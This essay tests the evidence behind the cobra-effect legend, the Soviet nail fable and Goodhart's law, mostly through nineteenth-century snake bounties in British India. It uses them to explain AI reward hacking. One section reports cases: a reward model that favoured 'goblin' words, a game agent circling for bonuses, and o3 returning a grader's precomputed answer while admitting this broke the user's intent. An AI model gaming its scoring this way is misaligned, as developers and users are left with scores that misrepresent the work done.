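# The Cobra Effect, the Soviet Nail Factory and Other Doubtful Stories About Perverse Incentives

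## The stories and how to test them

A perverse incentive is a reward or rule that leads people to do the opposite of what its designer wanted. Economists explain the idea with a few examples. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed several of them, because AI systems that pursue a badly chosen objective fail in ways that look similar. Two of the borrowed examples are stories, one about snakes in colonial Delhi and one about nails in the Soviet Union. A third, Goodhart's law, is a single sentence.

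### The usual versions

In the Delhi story, nineteenth-century British officials worry about how many cobras the city has and offer a cash reward for every dead one. For a while there are fewer snakes. Then some residents start breeding cobras to kill for the reward. The officials find out and cancel it, the breeders release their now worthless snakes, and Delhi ends up with more cobras than before. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, gives the legend in roughly this form and credits the German economist Horst Siebert with the name "cobra effect", the title of a 2001 book. The term now covers any remedy that makes a problem worse by rewarding people for producing it. Small details vary between versions. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a survey of open problems in machine learning, a governor of Delhi pays for dead cobras, while in *Reinforcement Learning*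 (2024), an overview of the field, the officials pay for cobra heads.

In the nail story, a Soviet factory is given a target for the number of nails it makes, so it makes thousands of tiny ones. When the target changes to weight, it makes one enormous nail. The Hustle's *When targets and metrics are bad for business*, a newsletter piece, introduces the story as an old fable and has the giant nail dangling from the rafters. In other versions, the factory makes heavy spikes when the target is weight. In *Goodhart's Law*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, the factory makes tiny shoes instead of nails.

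Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A school's test scores, for example, become a less reliable guide to what pupils have learned once teachers' pay depends on the scores and lessons turn into test practice. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, but the wording is someone else's.

### Proxy, perverse incentive and reward hacking

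A proxy is something measurable that people reward in place of what they actually want. The officials in the Delhi story want fewer live cobras, but those are hard to count, so they pay for dead ones. Using a proxy is not foolish in itself, because most things worth wanting are hard to measure. AI developers have the same difficulty. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) lists user ratings as proxies for helpful conversation, benchmark scores as proxies for competence, and passed tests as proxies for working code.

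Rewarding a proxy causes trouble when people can raise the proxy without supplying the thing it stands for, and have a reason to do so. If their efforts make the original problem worse, the reward was a perverse incentive. By that definition, the nail story is a milder case than the cobra story. Useless nails waste iron and leave the builders about as well off as before, whereas the released cobras leave Delhi worse off than if the officials had done nothing.

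Reward hacking is the corresponding failure in AI, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. Some researchers prefer the term specification gaming. It happens because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task, a scoring program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, whether or not they did what the designers intended.

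OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a small and fairly harmless example. The company's models had begun to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI let users pick a personality for the chatbot, and for one of these, "Nerdy", the developers had trained the models with a reward meant to favour a playful, nerdy style. When they later compared answers to the same problem, they found that the reward partly favoured particular words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, it tended to give answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" a higher score, so the models used such words more often. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting.

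Other cases are less charming. For years the standard example was a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes: the game does not directly reward progress around the course, and the AI player drove its boat in circles picking up bonuses instead of finishing the race. That program had no notion of what a race is for. Recent language models do. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a case in which OpenAI's model o3, given the job of writing a fast piece of code, located the correct answer that the scoring program had already worked out and handed that back. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, asked o3 about one plan of this kind, whether it kept to the user's intention, and got the answer "no" ten times out of ten. (METR also notes that "reward hacking" is a slightly loose name here. A model under test receives no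 reward for its score, and has presumably carried the habit over from training.)

Current AI models differ widely in how often they game tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%.

### Why people who explain AI like these stories

An exact account of the same failure takes some work. OpenAI offers one in a technical explanation that opens with the Goodhart sentence. The company would like its models to give helpful and accurate answers, but only a careful human reader can judge that, and careful readers are slow and expensive. So the developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and treat its predictions as the proxy. (These predictions can go wrong in dull ways. *Deep Reinforcement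 Learning* (2026), a textbook, has the example of a reward model that associates length with quality, from which a language model learns to ramble.)

The simplest way to use such a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest predicted score. Increasing n means optimising the proxy more strongly. OpenAI measures the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the model's original distribution, in nats. In OpenAI's work on summarising texts, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 answers to each question to reach 10 nats.

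*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a formal treatment of the subject, includes a graph of the general pattern, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward rises for a time and then drops. The Delhi story follows the same pattern, with first fewer cobras and then more, and a listener can understand it within half a minute and without any mathematics. I think that is enough to explain most of its appeal.

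The stories also make reward hacking seem familiar, since most people have seen someone get around a rule, even if they have never watched a training run. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) uses a colonial reward for rat tails in Hanoi to present reward hacking as one form of a broader problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the same story to explain the gaming of proxies to general readers. The AI cases are harder to dismiss as bugs if human institutions have the same problem.

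That last step requires more of a story than clarity. *Reinforcement Learning* calls both the cobra story and Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* parables, and nobody expects the poem to be documented. But the cobra story names a real city and government, so a listener may fairly take it as something that happened, and therefore as evidence that such things do happen. Some tellers are uneasy about this. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* adds the words "as the story goes". Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II*, a long blog post on Goodhart's law, tells the story, says the history is less clear, and asks why people keep using it when better-documented cases are available.

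### Five claims in one story

A bounty story sounds like a single event, but it contains five claims:

1. Officials offered a reward.
2. People could game it, that is, collect the money without reducing the problem.
3. People did game it.
4. Officials noticed and withdrew the reward.
5. The problem ended up worse than before.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A government order or an account book can establish whether a reward existed. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an investigation by the Indian snake-rescue organisation Friends of Snakes Society, cites such payments in the Madras Presidency, a province of British India that began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. These payments don't show whether anyone was breeding cobras.

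You can usually work out whether people could game a reward by thinking through its terms, without evidence that anyone has cheated. A bounty on rat tails can be gamed because a tail can be cut off a living rat. Breeding cobras pays better if officials accept newly hatched snakes than if breeders have to feed each one until it is grown. In 1877 the Government of Bombay argued that offering higher rewards for snakes "would be simply to put a premium on breeding them". This was a prediction, and as the Friends of Snakes Society points out, the government cited no actual breeder. In AI research, too, a reward that can be gamed is not always gamed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites experiments in which researchers deliberately built proxy rewards for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five.

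Showing that people gamed a reward requires first-hand evidence, such as an inspector's report, a court case or a confession. A jump in payments is not enough. Payments for dead snakes could rise because people were breeding them, but also because more people were hunting, because snakes were being brought in from the next district, or because a clerk was recording snakes that never existed.

Rewards end for many reasons, chiefly money, so a cancellation is weak evidence of fraud unless the officials gave fraud as their reason. Testing the claim that the problem got worse requires counts from before and after, which are hard to get for wild snakes. The number of carcasses handed in depends on how hard people hunted, and snakebite deaths are also only a proxy. Sir Joseph Fayrer, the physician who compiled the Indian figures in 1878, called the returns "very imperfect". Even good counts would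 not establish the cause, since a wet year may also bring more snakes.

Someone who thinks each of a story's five claims is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should think the whole story is about 33% likely (0.8 to the fifth power).

### Four standings

Each claim falls into one of four categories: contemporary records show it, someone alleged it at the time, it appears only in later retellings, or records contradict it. Claims within the same story are judged separately, because evidence that a reward was offered isn't evidence that anyone farmed snakes to collect it.

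A contemporary record is a document made at the time of the events by someone in a position to know what happened. In September 1873 a British newspaper, the *Morning Advertiser*, reported on the Madras rewards and added that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras to get them. The report was written at the time, but the writer was repeating what unnamed others had said. It is therefore good evidence that the rumour was circulating in 1873, but poor evidence that anyone bred cobras. The Bombay resolution of 1877 likewise shows what officials believed.

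The number of later retellings matters very little, because fifty books that copy one another provide no more evidence than one. It matters more whether any of the writers had seen an older source. A story known only from later retellings may still be true, since archives burn and clerks leave things out, but it has no reliable support yet.

Records that contradict a story are stronger evidence against it than a failure to find records that support it. Account books might show, for example, that payments continued for years after the supposed cancellation. How much a failed search matters depends on what records one would expect to find. A government that counted dead snakes by the month would probably have left some trace of a large fraud, but a villager with three cobras could easily have escaped notice. Expert opinion from the time is weaker evidence than a contradictory record but stronger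 than a failed search. In 1887 the honorary secretary of the Bombay Natural History Society wrote that breeding snakes in confinement for the reward was "highly improbable". This counts against the claim, but it is a judgement of what was likely, not an observation that nobody tried.

The nail story involves a production target rather than a bounty, so it does not divide into the same five claims as the others. The four standings still apply to each of its parts: that planners set targets by number or by weight, that factories distorted their output to meet them, and that one factory made a single giant nail. For the Goodhart sentence, the questions are who wrote it and what Goodhart wrote instead. Readers can check both in published sources.

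## What the records say about snake rewards in British India

Snakes killed about 20,000 people a year in British India, according to official returns, and doctors could do very little for anyone who had taken a full bite from a cobra. In the 1860s John Shortt, a physician working in India, offered 500 rupees for an antidote that worked, and the Maharajah of Travancore added another 1,000. Shortt insisted on supplying the cobras and running the trials himself, which made the prize hard to win by cheating, and according to the Friends of Snakes Society nobody ever won it. Provincial governments paid for dead snakes, which were easier to supply than an antidote.

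Snake rewards were paid in rupees and annas, with 16 annas to the rupee. Two annas were worth about threepence in British money, and in Bengal in 1874 they were roughly a day's wage.

### What the provinces paid

Bombay had been paying for snakes for more than fifteen years by the time of the well-known Madras scheme of 1872. In 1869, the small district of Bancoora in Lower Bengal took in 44,450 snakes between late May and early December, mostly at four annas each. In *Indian Snakes* (1874), the army surgeon Edward Nicholson estimated that the Bancoora effort cost at least 10,000 rupees and that doing the same across India would cost 170 million rupees a year.

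In Madras, people handed in 74 snakes in March 1872 at two annas each, and the government paid out 18 shillings and sixpence. In March 1873 they handed in 425,057, for £5,313. The total for the year was more than 1.25 million snakes and £15,728. The *Morning Advertiser* correspondent who passed on the breeding rumour gave these figures in September 1873 and thought they would have been three times as high if people in every part of the Presidency had been equally keen.

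The sums are correct. At threepence each, 74 snakes cost 222 pence, or 18 shillings and sixpence, and 425,057 snakes cost £5,313. The year's £15,728 would buy 1,258,240 snakes, a third of them in March 1873 alone. But correct arithmetic doesn't show what kind of snakes they were.

Many of the snakes brought in for rewards may have been harmless. Nicholson took over the rewards in Bangalore, in neighbouring Mysore, in 1873, and found that only about 5% of the snakes the town had paid for in 1871 were venomous. An office messenger's word was often enough to get a snake accepted. Educated Europeans made mistakes too. Nicholson knew an Englishman with a reputation as a snake expert who took a harmless rat snake for a cobra and pointed out what he thought were its poison fangs. In effect, these schemes paid for dead snakes that looked dangerous to a clerk, and people could supply plenty of those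 without making anyone safer. It is impossible to say how many people did this knowingly.

On 28 May 1873 the Madras government limited the reward to cobras and halved it to one anna. The *Morning Advertiser* correspondent supposed that the government had "repented of its liberality". The Friends of Snakes Society says the concern was clearly financial. It infers this from the size of the bill, since neither it nor the newspaper quotes any reasons from the order. The inference is reasonable, because expense led to a similar cut in Bangalore, where Nicholson was receiving an average of 32 venomous snakes a day in August 1873. The reward there fell from eight annas to three, and Nicholson says the expense was the reason.

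Money does not fully explain why Madras kept the reward for cobras and dropped it for all other snakes. The cobra may have been the only snake most people could recognise, so the change would have stopped payments for harmless ones. Concern about breeding is an unlikely reason, because a government that thought people were farming cobras would probably not have kept the reward for cobras alone.

Bengal's reward, by contrast, brought in few cobras. The province ran a six-month trial from November, the wrong season for snakes, and offered two annas a cobra. In December 1874 the *Friend of India and Statesman* called the result an "almost complete failure". In Howrah, hunters had to catch the cobras alive and carry them for several hours to a government station. Most divisions reported none, and the few districts that took part reported numbers like 3, 11 and 21.

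By 1878 most provinces offered some kind of snake reward. The first column of figures below comes from a table in Sir Joseph Fayrer's paper of that year, *Destruction of life by wild animals and venomous snakes in India*, as transcribed by the Friends of Snakes Society. The other columns are based on the returns for 1889 that Fayrer presented in London in March 1892, in *On Serpent-Worship and on the Venomous Snakes of India*. The averages are the money paid divided by the number of snakes destroyed.

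| Province | Reward per snake, 1878 | Snakes destroyed, 1889 | Average paid per snake, 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 4 annas | 41,189 | 1.3 annas |
| Bombay | ½ anna to 4 annas | 433,795 | 0.3 annas |
| Central Provinces | 1 rupee | 1,395 | 6.4 annas |
| Madras | 1 anna | 340 | 2.3 annas |
| North-West Provinces (1889: with Oudh) | 2 rupees | 25,663 | 2.0 annas |
| Punjab | 2 annas | 68,501 | 1.9 annas |

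The averages are rough, because some provinces counted snakes for which they paid no reward. Lower Burma, for example, reported 6,178 snakes in 1889 and paid for none. Even so, the two rupees for the North-West Provinces look doubtful next to an average of two annas eleven years later. Either the rate had dropped to a sixteenth or someone wrote "rupees" instead of "annas".

In Madras, the odd case, the count fell from 1.25 million snakes in a year to 340 in 1889 and none in 1890. Snakes killed 1,424 people there in 1890, so the Presidency had clearly not run out of them. These counts mostly measure how much a government was willing to pay and how carefully its clerks checked what they were paying for.

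### The breeding rumour

The allegation first appears in that *Morning Advertiser* report, which took its information from the *Medical Times and Gazette*. The correspondent more or less dismisses it immediately, reasoning that people had no need to breed snakes because Madras had so much uncultivated scrub that there seemed to be "no limit to the number of snakes which might be captured".

Nicholson's figures support that. He estimated from the numbers people brought in that the country around Bangalore held about 1,000 cobras to the square mile, and that other parts of India had about as many venomous snakes. His estimate is rough, but at that density some 1,260 square miles would have supplied the whole Madras total, even if every snake had been venomous. The timing doesn't fit hatchlings either. Cobras at Bangalore hatched in May and early June, and the surge of snakes in Madras came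 in March. Anyone selling farmed cobras in March would have had to feed them for nine months first.

The rumour next appears in Bengal. In December 1876 an English local paper, the *Driffield Times*, reported that people in Bengal had killed 82,391 cobras in 1875, and passed on an insinuation that "nine-tenths of the slain cobras were reared" in the back yard of "the wily Hindoo". That would be about 74,000 home-reared cobras. The Friends of Snakes Society calls this absurd and points to the handful of snakes from the trial reported in 1874. The comparison is a little unfair, as the Society partly admits, because the trial ran outside the snake season. Bancoora, a small district, is a better guide. It collected 44,450 snakes in the rainy season of 1869, though many of them were probably not venomous. A whole province could plausibly find 82,391 cobras in a year without breeders.

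Officials took the idea more seriously than the newspapers did. In April 1877, while reviewing the returns for 1876, the Government of Bombay predicted that higher rewards would encourage breeding. One coastal district, Ratnagiri, had accounted for 140,828 snakes in those returns. Ten years later, the government asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether there was any truth in rumours that people in Ratnagiri and the neighbouring district of Satara were frequently breeding snakes for the money.

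In *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887), H. M. Phipson, the natural history society's honorary secretary, called such breeding "highly improbable". As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement, and he doubted that the two common vipers of those districts could do so outside a carefully built snake house. He attributed the rumours to people who worked in the jungle, who often picked up snakes' eggs, kept them until they hatched, and claimed the reward if the young were poisonous. Others had possibly kept pregnant saw-scaled vipers, which give birth to live young, until they could claim for the litter as well. Phipson saw little or no harm in this and thought the egg collecting "should be encouraged".

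In this letter, Phipson gives an informed opinion, with one colleague agreeing, but describes no visit to either district and no interviews. The Friends of Snakes Society overstates the letter by presenting it as an expert investigation with an unequivocal result. The natural history society treated the question as open. The note printed under the letter says that district officers often mentioned such rumours, and that "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better".

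Fayrer, by then the senior medical adviser at the India Office in London, was more definite. In a note of November 1891 he wrote that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes", because they take so long to grow. The Home Department in Calcutta sent copies to the provincial governments in January 1892. At the London meeting that March, Beatson, a retired army doctor with thirty years' service in India, said rewards led people to keep snakes and breed them. Fayrer cut in, "That would not pay." Beatson replied that he had heard it had been done. Fayrer was still unconvinced at the end of the evening, and said the real waste was the money given away for harmless snakes.

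Fayrer wanted more rewards, and people used snake breeding as an argument against them, so he had a motive to dismiss that argument. The Friends of Snakes Society argues that he is an especially good witness because he favoured killing snakes and had every reason to defend the reward system, but that seems to make him a less reliable witness on breeding.

Nicholson is a better witness because he had the opposite motive. He thought the rewards were a ridiculous waste of public money. In his chapter on extermination schemes, published in 1874 just after the rumour appeared in print, he complained about payments for harmless snakes, labourers turning into "snake-hunting loafers", and how much of the money would go on drink. He didn't mention breeding, which would have been his best argument. He had also examined more than a thousand cobras brought in for rewards. If breeding had been common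 around Bangalore, he would very probably have known of it and said so, though his silence doesn't prove that nobody bred snakes.

The most direct statement on the other side comes from a later source, William Eleroy Curtis's *Modern India*, a collection of letters he wrote for the *Chicago Record-Herald* in the winter of 1903–04. Curtis reports that the government paid out less than usual in 1901–02 because it had discovered that "certain enterprising persons" were breeding snakes for the reward. He says that claimants would from then on have to show that their snakes had been wild. Curtis had official returns from the government in Calcutta, and he states the discovery as a fact.

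There are reasons to be careful with his claim. His chapter *About Snakes and Tigers* does not name a breeder, a place or the official who made the discovery. The fall in spending he is explaining is small, from an average of about $36,000 a year to $33,270, and those totals include rewards for tigers and other animals. He also says the government paid a dollar for every snake skin, but at that rate the 69,668 snakes in his figures would have cost more than twice what he says it spent on all animals. Still, it is a specific claim about a recent event, from someone with access to officials, and the Friends of Snakes Society's report does not discuss it. The Society says it has found no contemporary documents on any cobra-breeding operation and no record of a prosecution. If officials uncovered a fraud in 1901 and changed the rules because of it, there ought to be letters about it.

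### What a clutch of eggs was worth

Fayrer's argument that breeding would not pay depends on rewards being paid only for full-grown snakes. Phipson's letter shows that this was not so in Bombay, where people claimed rewards for newly hatched snakes. It was probably not so in Bangalore either. Of 1,000 cobras that people brought to Nicholson between May and August, 230 were that season's young, 12 to 16 inches long.

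Fayrer himself says that a cobra lays 20 to 30 eggs. If all of them hatch and each hatchling earns the full reward, a clutch is worth the following:

| Reward per snake | 20 hatchlings | 30 hatchlings | Days' wages, at 2 annas a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ anna (lowest Bombay rate, 1878) | 10 annas | 15 annas | 5 to 7½ |
| 1 anna (Madras after May 1873) | 1 rupee 4 annas | 1 rupee 14 annas | 10 to 15 |
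| 2 annas (Madras, 1872–73) | 2 rupees 8 annas | 3 rupees 12 annas | 20 to 30 |
| 4 annas (Bengal, 1878) | 5 rupees | 7 rupees 8 annas | 40 to 60 |
| 8 annas (Bangalore, until mid-1873) | 10 rupees | 15 rupees | 80 to 120 |

These are upper limits. The largest broods Nicholson knew of had 19 young, and some eggs always fail. But even if only half of a 20-egg clutch hatched, the rewards would have equalled ten days' wages for a Madras villager in 1872, so anyone who found a nest had good reason to wait. A pregnant cobra was worth one reward dead and perhaps twenty if its owner could keep it alive until it laid. The 230 young snakes in Bangalore amount to about a dozen large broods, so a few patient people could have supplied them all.

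None of this increased the number of snakes, though. The eggs would have hatched in the scrub anyway, and the hatchlings people handed in never grew up. Most young snakes die before they are big enough to be much of a danger, so the government was getting poor value, but it was not making the problem worse. For the cobra story to be true, people must have kept adult cobras and bred young that would not otherwise have existed.

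The arithmetic does not rule out breeding cobras for the reward. Nicholson cites observations on European snakes which suggest that they begin to breed at about three years old, and Fayrer is right that nobody would feed a cobra for three years to earn two annas. But a breeder could start with wild adults and sell the young as soon as they hatched. At two annas a head, a pair that produced 20 hatchlings a year would earn twenty days' wages. Before the cost of food, that would pay for about half an hour's work a day, assuming a ten-hour working day.

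Keeping the snakes alive was the harder part. Nicholson kept many snakes and never saw a captive cobra eat. He thought that they starved themselves to death within a month or six weeks unless someone fed them by force, and snake charmers kept theirs alive by forcing milk or curds down their throats. Every egg he tried to keep in sand or sawdust shrivelled up, though he believed that compost from a dung heap would work. A villager with experience of snakes might have managed this on a small scale. Breeding cobras in thousands of back yards is much less plausible, especially when a hunter could earn the same two annas from an afternoon in the scrub.

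### Delhi, and the released snakes

None of these documents describes a reward scheme in Delhi, which was then part of the province of Punjab. The early rumours come from Madras, Bengal and two districts of Bombay, all far from Delhi. Fayrer's note of 1891, Beatson's remark and Curtis's report are about India in general.

Punjab was paying two annas a snake in 1878, and people in or near Delhi may well have been able to claim the reward. Only Bombay destroyed more snakes than Punjab in 1889. The next year the number destroyed in Punjab fell by more than half, from 68,501 to 29,941, and the money paid fell from about 8,200 rupees to 4,313. This fall might be a starting point for defending the Delhi story, but the returns give no reason for it and no separate figure for Delhi, and deaths from snakebite in Punjab also fell that year, from 915 to 834.

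No one in these sources describes breeders releasing their snakes, not even the Bombay government, Beatson or Curtis, who all believed that people bred them. People in India did sometimes release captive cobras for other reasons. Nicholson mentions snake charmers who released their cobras when they were close to starving, and Fayrer describes Hindu families who would catch a cobra in the house, carry it to a field in an earthen jar and let it go. A mass release would have made no sense in Madras in 1873, because a breeder could still hand in each cobra for an anna.

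### The five claims

The Friends of Snakes Society, a conservation group that wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect" because it regards the story as a colonial slur, first published its findings in 2025 and has since added files from the National Archives of India. It concludes that the story almost certainly never happened. For the whole story, set in Delhi and ending with the released snakes, that is a fair conclusion. For breeding alone it is too strong. Somebody in India may well have bred a few snakes for the money, and the evidence is too thin to say more than that. Claim by claim:

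1. **Officials offered a reward.** Contemporary records show this for most of British India, including Punjab. For the city of Delhi it is likely but undocumented.

2. **People could game it.** Contemporary records show this too. Clerks paid for harmless snakes, and in Bombay people could claim on hatchlings.

3. **People did game it.** Governments certainly paid for large numbers of harmless snakes, though some of the people who brought them in were honestly mistaken. The Society also notes that Fayrer's 1878 paper describes officials who falsified records or paid inflated claims in earlier wildlife schemes. Breeding is only an allegation. People repeated it for thirty years without naming a single breeder.

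4. **Officials noticed and withdrew the reward.** Officials believed the rumour, and in Bombay they used it as a reason not to pay more. The records contradict a cancellation in Madras in 1873, where the government cut the reward and kept paying. Curtis alone reports that officials discovered breeding and acted on it, and what he describes is a stricter rule of proof.

5. **The problem ended up worse than before.** This appears only in later retellings. The nearest thing to a test is in Madras, where snakes killed 2,192 people in 1869, before the two-anna reward, and 1,424 in 1890, when the province recorded no snakes destroyed. Twenty years of patchy reporting lie between those two figures, so they say little about what the reward did, but they give no sign of a province overrun with abandoned cobras.

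## How the Delhi cobra story took its present form

The nineteenth-century documents record only a rumour that people in India were breeding snakes for the reward. The modern story adds that this happened in Delhi, that officials cancelled the reward, and that the breeders then released their snakes. It is hard to find out who added these details.

### From Mark Twain to a church manual

Mark Twain joked about the rumour in the autobiography he worked on until shortly before his death in 1910. Flies were troubling the household in Hartford, Connecticut, so his wife Olivia decided to pay the butler, George, for every fly he killed, and the children saw a chance to get rich. Twain writes that any government could have warned her that paying for the scalps of American wolves, Australian rabbits or Indian snakes is the surest way to get more of them, because "every patriot goes to raising them."

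Twain's version includes the breeding and the increase in animals, but not Delhi, a cancelled reward or a release. He gives no source. Snakes don't have scalps, so he was probably not working from an official return. He had toured India in 1896 and could have picked up the rumour there. But he applies the same joke to American wolves and Australian rabbits, which suggests that bounty breeding was already a stock joke that people could tell about any pest in any country.

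The next reference after Twain comes nearly ninety years later and is cited in Wikipedia's article *Perverse incentive*, which tells the full Delhi story. For the sentence in which the government scraps the reward and the breeders free their cobras, the article cites page 126 of the *NCD Implementation Guide* (1996), a manual on church growth by Christian Schwarz. Wikipedia takes this citation second-hand from another church book, Leslie Brickman's *Preparing the 21st Century Church* (2002). The only other source cited for that sentence is a 2021 Bloomberg article.

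If the reference is right, the ending was in print five years before the economist Horst Siebert named the cobra effect. The footnote is weak evidence for that, because editors often attach a reference that supports only part of a sentence. We also can't tell from it where Schwarz heard the story. Schwarz is German, as was Siebert, so German speakers and consultants may already have been passing the anecdote around in the 1990s, but this is a guess.

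### What Siebert did with it

Siebert was well placed to popularize a phrase. He ran the Kiel Institute of World Economics from 1989 to 2003 and for most of that time also sat on the council of economists that advises the German government. In *Germany's Economic Ills*, the American economist Martin Feldstein describes Siebert's comments on German policy as widely read. According to its subtitle, *Der Kobra-Effekt* is about how to avoid wrong turns in economic policy, and its library catalogue headings include "government failure". The revised edition, Siebert (2002), has 303 pages and a two-page bibliography, about what one would expect of a book for general readers.

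*Der Kobra-Effekt* (Heissenberger 2013), an article in an Austrian business magazine, summarises the anecdote and credits Siebert's book. The summary includes the breeding, the cancellation and the release, but it doesn't mention Delhi and gives no source. Heissenberger says Siebert "took up" the anecdote, which implies that it already existed.

It is unclear whether Siebert cited a source for the story, and neither the Friends of Snakes Society nor Heissenberger reports one. The Society says that he repeated the tale without checking historical records, and it lists the newspapers and government files it says he failed to consult. But it doesn't quote the passage or explain how it knows what he checked. Even if the book gives no source, Siebert may have looked for one.

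The cobra story didn't fit Siebert's own argument very well, which was about the German welfare state. The state deducted even small earnings from a family's benefits, so an unemployed parent with few skills could end up with less money by taking a job. That is a perverse incentive, but nobody is creating the problem to sell it to the government. Heissenberger stretches the term further by applying it to Germany's 2009 payments to people who scrapped an old car and bought a new one. The state subsidised about two million purchases, and a research institute in Halle estimated that 95% of the buyers would have bought a new car that year anyway. This wasted money, but it didn't leave Germany with more old cars.

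### The podcast

In October 2012 the American podcast Freakonomics Radio devoted an episode to the cobra effect. The host, Stephen Dubner, spoke to Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor at the University of Alberta, who was in Bogotá. The city was banning cars from the roads on certain days according to the last digit of the number plate, and one of Mehrotra's friends there had bought two cars to get round the rule. Mehrotra said that economists call this kind of thing the cobra effect, and he told the Delhi story.

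In Mehrotra's version, "the British governor, or whoever, the person in charge in Delhi" thought the city had too many cobras and put a bounty on them. The rest of the story was the usual one, from the farming of cobras to their release. Mehrotra gave no source and did not mention Siebert. Dubner told listeners that the term "goes back a while", but in 2012 it was eleven years old.

Mehrotra added that the release made Delhi's cobra problem worse "by a few orders of magnitude". If "a few" means three, that is a thousandfold increase. Had Delhi started with Nicholson's Bangalore figure of 1,000 cobras to the square mile, it would have ended up with one cobra for every 28 square feet. Mehrotra was a guest on a podcast and was evidently speaking casually.

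The story's governor is another reason for doubt. Delhi had no governor of its own in the nineteenth century. It was a provincial city in Punjab, and the British ruled India from Calcutta until they moved the capital to Delhi in the years after 1911. A storyteller who thinks of Delhi as the seat of British power is probably picturing the later Raj, so the setting may well have been added in the twentieth century.

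In that episode, Dubner did call the evidence on a different case, an American pig bounty, "a bit murky", after his producer had gone to Georgia to interview the people involved. Nobody on the programme examined the cobra story. Within days *The Dish*, the journalist Andrew Sullivan's blog, had reprinted Mehrotra's account without raising any doubt about it, under the title *When A Bounty Produces A Bounty*.

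Mehrotra's version is the first of these to describe the release of the snakes in the teller's own words. Siebert's 2001 book included the release if Heissenberger's summary is accurate, but Heissenberger wrote after the podcast and could have taken the ending from somewhere else. Schwarz included it in 1996 if Wikipedia's footnote is correct. No earlier version has turned up, though one may exist in a textbook or lecture. Nothing connects the release to anyone who was in India at the time.

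### Versions since 2012

Later versions mostly repeat the whole story. For example, *The Cobra effect* (2021), a post on the blog A Learning Day, includes every part, with cobra skins as proof of a kill.

| Telling | Delhi | Breeding | Cancellation | Release | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twain's autobiography | No | Yes | No | No | None |
| Schwarz (1996), going by Wikipedia's footnote | Unclear | Implied | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
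| Siebert (2001), going by Heissenberger | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None passed on |
| Mehrotra on Freakonomics (2012) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| A Learning a Day (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Wikipedia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Siebert, Schwarz at second hand, recent articles |

Historic UK's *The Cobra Effect*, a recent popular retelling that Wikipedia cites, credits Siebert as the first person to use the story as an analogy for other situations. However, Twain had used Indian snakes as an analogy for Connecticut flies about ninety years earlier.

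Some versions add details. In *Delhi's British government paid for dead cobras to cut…*, a newsletter piece from Consequences, the officials notice that claims stay high and begin to suspect the source. The breeders compare the cost of feeding their snakes with the cost of letting them go. The cobras outnumber the original population because the breeders raised them faster than they reproduce in the wild. These details plausibly explain how such a fraud would work, but none of them matches anything in the nineteenth-century documents. A writer who wants to explain a mechanism has to fill in the missing steps, and the next reader can't tell which steps were added.

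Some more recent writers doubt the story but tell it anyway. A Learning a Day says it is "unclear if this is a true story" but calls it a great reminder of the power of incentives. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, says the tale "may be apocryphal, but it instructs so wonderfully that it's worth a repeat".

### The doubters

The Freakonomics podcast made the name "cobra effect" popular with an episode called "The Cobra Effect". In it, Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University who had found records of a rat bounty in colonial Hanoi, became the first person to propose dropping the name: "I'm pushing for the rat effect, in lieu of the cobra effect."

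Bibek Debroy, an economist who chaired the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, made the same contrast in *Cobra skin and rat tails*, a November 2019 column in The Week. He wrote that Vann's rat story was true, but that he had seen nothing to suggest the Delhi incident ever occurred, "though it is a wonderful story". Debroy also notes that people use it to argue that governments should intervene only when absolutely necessary. The rumour had a similar use from early on. In 1877 the Bombay government cited the danger of breeding as a reason not to raise its rewards, and Siebert told the story to criticise welfare payments. People who already want the government to spend less are unlikely to check a story that supports their view.

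*The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)*, a post on the blog Unintended Consequences, reports that a search for the original documents found nothing. Its writer believes the episode never happened and asks readers to send any primary source they have. The post still proposes that the officials should have ended the bounty within a month, before any breeder was ready, or paid less than the cost of raising a cobra to maturity. The second idea would not have worked in the Bombay Presidency, where people were claiming the reward on newly hatched snakes.

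In 2024 Le Breton wrote that there was "little evidence" for the tale and attributed its success to economists, business gurus and academics. She thought its popularity among them showed something about the stories people choose to believe.

Debroy and the blogger both reported finding nothing, which is weak evidence unless one knows where they looked. The Friends of Snakes Society strengthened the case against the story considerably in 2025 by publishing the documents from 1873 to 1892. In them, a rumour passes between newspapers and officials, who never name a breeder. Unlike the others, the Society also asked people to stop using the term "cobra effect".

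### Whether to keep the name

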